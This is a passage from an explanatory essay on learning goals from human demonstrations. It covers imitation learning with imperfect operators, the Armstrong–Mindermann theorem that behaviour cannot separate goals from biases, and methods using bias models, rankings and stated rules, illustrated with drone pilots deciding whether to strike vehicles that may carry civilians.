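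Twenty people each used a joystick to play air hockey with a robot arm for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck. Sagheb and Losey trained controllers on samples of 10 to 160 seconds of this play. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, the Counter-BC robot hit the puck more often than robots trained by plain cloning or by two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. On the simulated can-moving task with six operators of mixed skill, it improved on plain cloning by 21% and on a clone with memory by 15%. In a simulated car race, it improved on plain cloning by 2,370%, which suggests that the plain clone made almost no progress.

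Engineers have to choose Δ, and too large a value can make the result worse than plain cloning. Sagheb and Losey also assume that all the demonstrators want the same thing. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the network will probably settle on one side. That is fine for a car, but if the demonstrators have different goals, the network will probably settle on just one goal.

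Counter-BC helps when operators' mistakes are scattered, but not when they all make the same one. If every driver brakes 8 metres late, the circles of nearby actions may include braking on time, but they also include braking 16 metres late, and the method has no basis for choosing the right one. It is even less useful against misconduct. The drone pilots in Kherson who waited for a car door to open intended to attack civilians, so a machine that inferred their intentions perfectly would do so more reliably than they did.

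### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of recorded behaviour can settle what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. The record shows only the result:

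planner(reward) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the recorded behaviour is enough to prove this. More data does not help, because the theorem already assumes we know what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, a machine that has to act can't rule out making a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

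A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations of a pilot's behaviour turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- The pilot wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The pilot wants to take exactly the actions he takes, and is perfectly rational.
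- The pilot wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what he wants.

Each explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. A pilot who wants to spare civilians and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to kill them and is equally bad at it, and the programs describing the two pilots are about the same length.

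This part of the argument holds for any "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when each bias appears and how strong it is.

### One log, two pilots

A less absurd pair of explanations matters more for drones. Suppose the log shows a pilot who, on seeing a suspicious vehicle, fires within two seconds 90% of the time and otherwise waits to look more closely. The chance that the people inside are civilians is 10%. With β at 1, the noisy-human model needs firing to be ahead of waiting by 2.2 points, and either of these pilots would fit:

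| | Calm and indifferent | Careful but panicking |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a quick strike | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Penalty for killing civilians | 0 | 50 |
| Expected penalty at a 10% chance | 0 | 5 |
| Push towards firing from panic | 0 | 5 |
| Total in favour of firing | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| What the pilot's goals alone favour | Firing, by 2.2 | Waiting, by 2.8 |

A drone that pursued the first pilot's goals would always fire, and one that pursued the second pilot's goals would always wait.

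Recordings of other situations can settle the matter only if someone first assumes how panic works. If the chance of civilians is 50%, the second pilot's expected penalty rises to 25, and with the same push from panic he would almost never fire. If the log shows that he still fires 90% of the time, he looks indifferent. But a crowded scene may frighten him more, so that the push from panic also rises to 25.

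Evidence about how the pilot reached the decision could help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has a better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same call. A drone pilot's pulse and voice might distinguish panic from calm, though someone would still have to decide whether a racing pulse means fear or excitement.

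### Assuming a known bias

One reply to the theorem is to supply the missing assumption. If psychologists know that frightened pilots fire early, engineers can include that effect in their model of the pilot and subtract it. In the table, engineers who assume that panic pushes the pilot 5 points toward firing can infer the penalty of 50 for killing civilians.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. Treating a consistently biased person's errors as random could give a worse estimate of the reward than making no inference at all. Assuming the right kind of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong. With the right model, a biased person's behavior could reveal more about the reward than a rational person's. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not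 she cares about speed, while a short-sighted driver who wants to go fast starts to overtake on the wrong side.

Engineers who don't know which bias an operator has can give the machine a list of possibilities. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that learns to sort short screws from long ones when a person points to a short one. Some people point to the longest of the short screws, which shows where the boundary is, and others point to any short screw. The robot kept track of both possibilities and made fewer errors than one that assumed everyone used the same strategy, but it could only consider strategies on its list.

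A wrong model of the operator can do serious damage. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines machines that are mistaken about which options a person had. Suppose a driver swerves because a lorry is too close behind her for her to brake. A machine that doesn't account for the lorry will infer that she likes swerving. In the paper's most extreme case, the machine mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of the true reward.

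Hong and colleagues asked how accurate the model has to be. For continuous actions such as steering, they prove that for any set of recordings, a human could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still produce a very large error in the inferred reward. That human has to be odd in exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition they prove a reassuring result:

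expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The model's error is the KL divergence between the assumed and the real behaviour, and c measures how clearly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. Halving the model's error halves the bound. In tests with simulated biases and with human players of a lunar-lander game, small errors in the model also did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

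But this condition is hard to meet, because behaviour has to respond to the reward in every situation. On an empty road, a driver behaves the same way however much she cares about children's lives, so c is zero for that part of the reward and the bound gives no protection. The proof also assumes that the right model of the human would lead to a single correct reward, so it doesn't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

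### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to measure the bias on tasks where the goal is known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 7,000 simulated demonstrations with known rewards, so that it learned how the demonstrator turned goals into actions. They then used the network to infer the rewards behind another 1,000 demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted.

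A planner that pursued the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. It earned 79.7% when the network assumed the human was noisy, and 67.0% when it assumed the human was perfect. Assuming perfection worked well for demonstrators with a consistent bias, since they usually still reached the best square, but the planner earned only 8.5% under that assumption when the demonstrator was just noisy.

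In a second version, the network had no known rewards but started from the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly rational. It earned 86.4% with that assumption and 2.6% without it, much as the theorem would suggest. The network also planned imperfectly, which lost more reward than learning the bias gained. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planning program earned 98.1% and the network about 87%.

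The method assumes that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks. A drone pilot could fly simulated missions with a stated goal and labelled civilians, and engineers could measure how often he fires too early. But he may not panic in a simulator, and then the engineers would wrongly attribute his early strikes in combat to his goals.

### Adding rankings and stated rules

Rankings add a second person's judgement, usually a calmer one. If reviewers rank the missions in which the pilot waited above those in which he fired at once, a reward that favours early strikes no longer fits the evidence. This assumes that the reviewers are honest and know what happened, but American commanders would presumably have ranked the Kabul strike highly in the first days after it. A ranking is also human behaviour, so the theorem applies to the reviewers too.

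Stating rules is more direct than inferring them from the pilot's behavior. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it knows in advance which features of a run are good and which are bad. An engineer could fix the penalty for killing civilians at 50 and use the log only to learn the rest, such as how to follow a vehicle or hold a steady view. The drone would then wait if there was a 10% chance that civilians were present, whichever pilot it had learned from. Engineers who want a lawful drone have to choose its goals themselves, but they don't need to work out what the pilot wanted.

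Like Arkin's governor, the drone would still depend on accurate recognition. If it estimates a 2% chance that civilians are present when the chance is really 40%, it calculates an expected penalty of 1 point instead of 20. Because 1 point is less than the 2.2 points for a quick strike, the drone fires.
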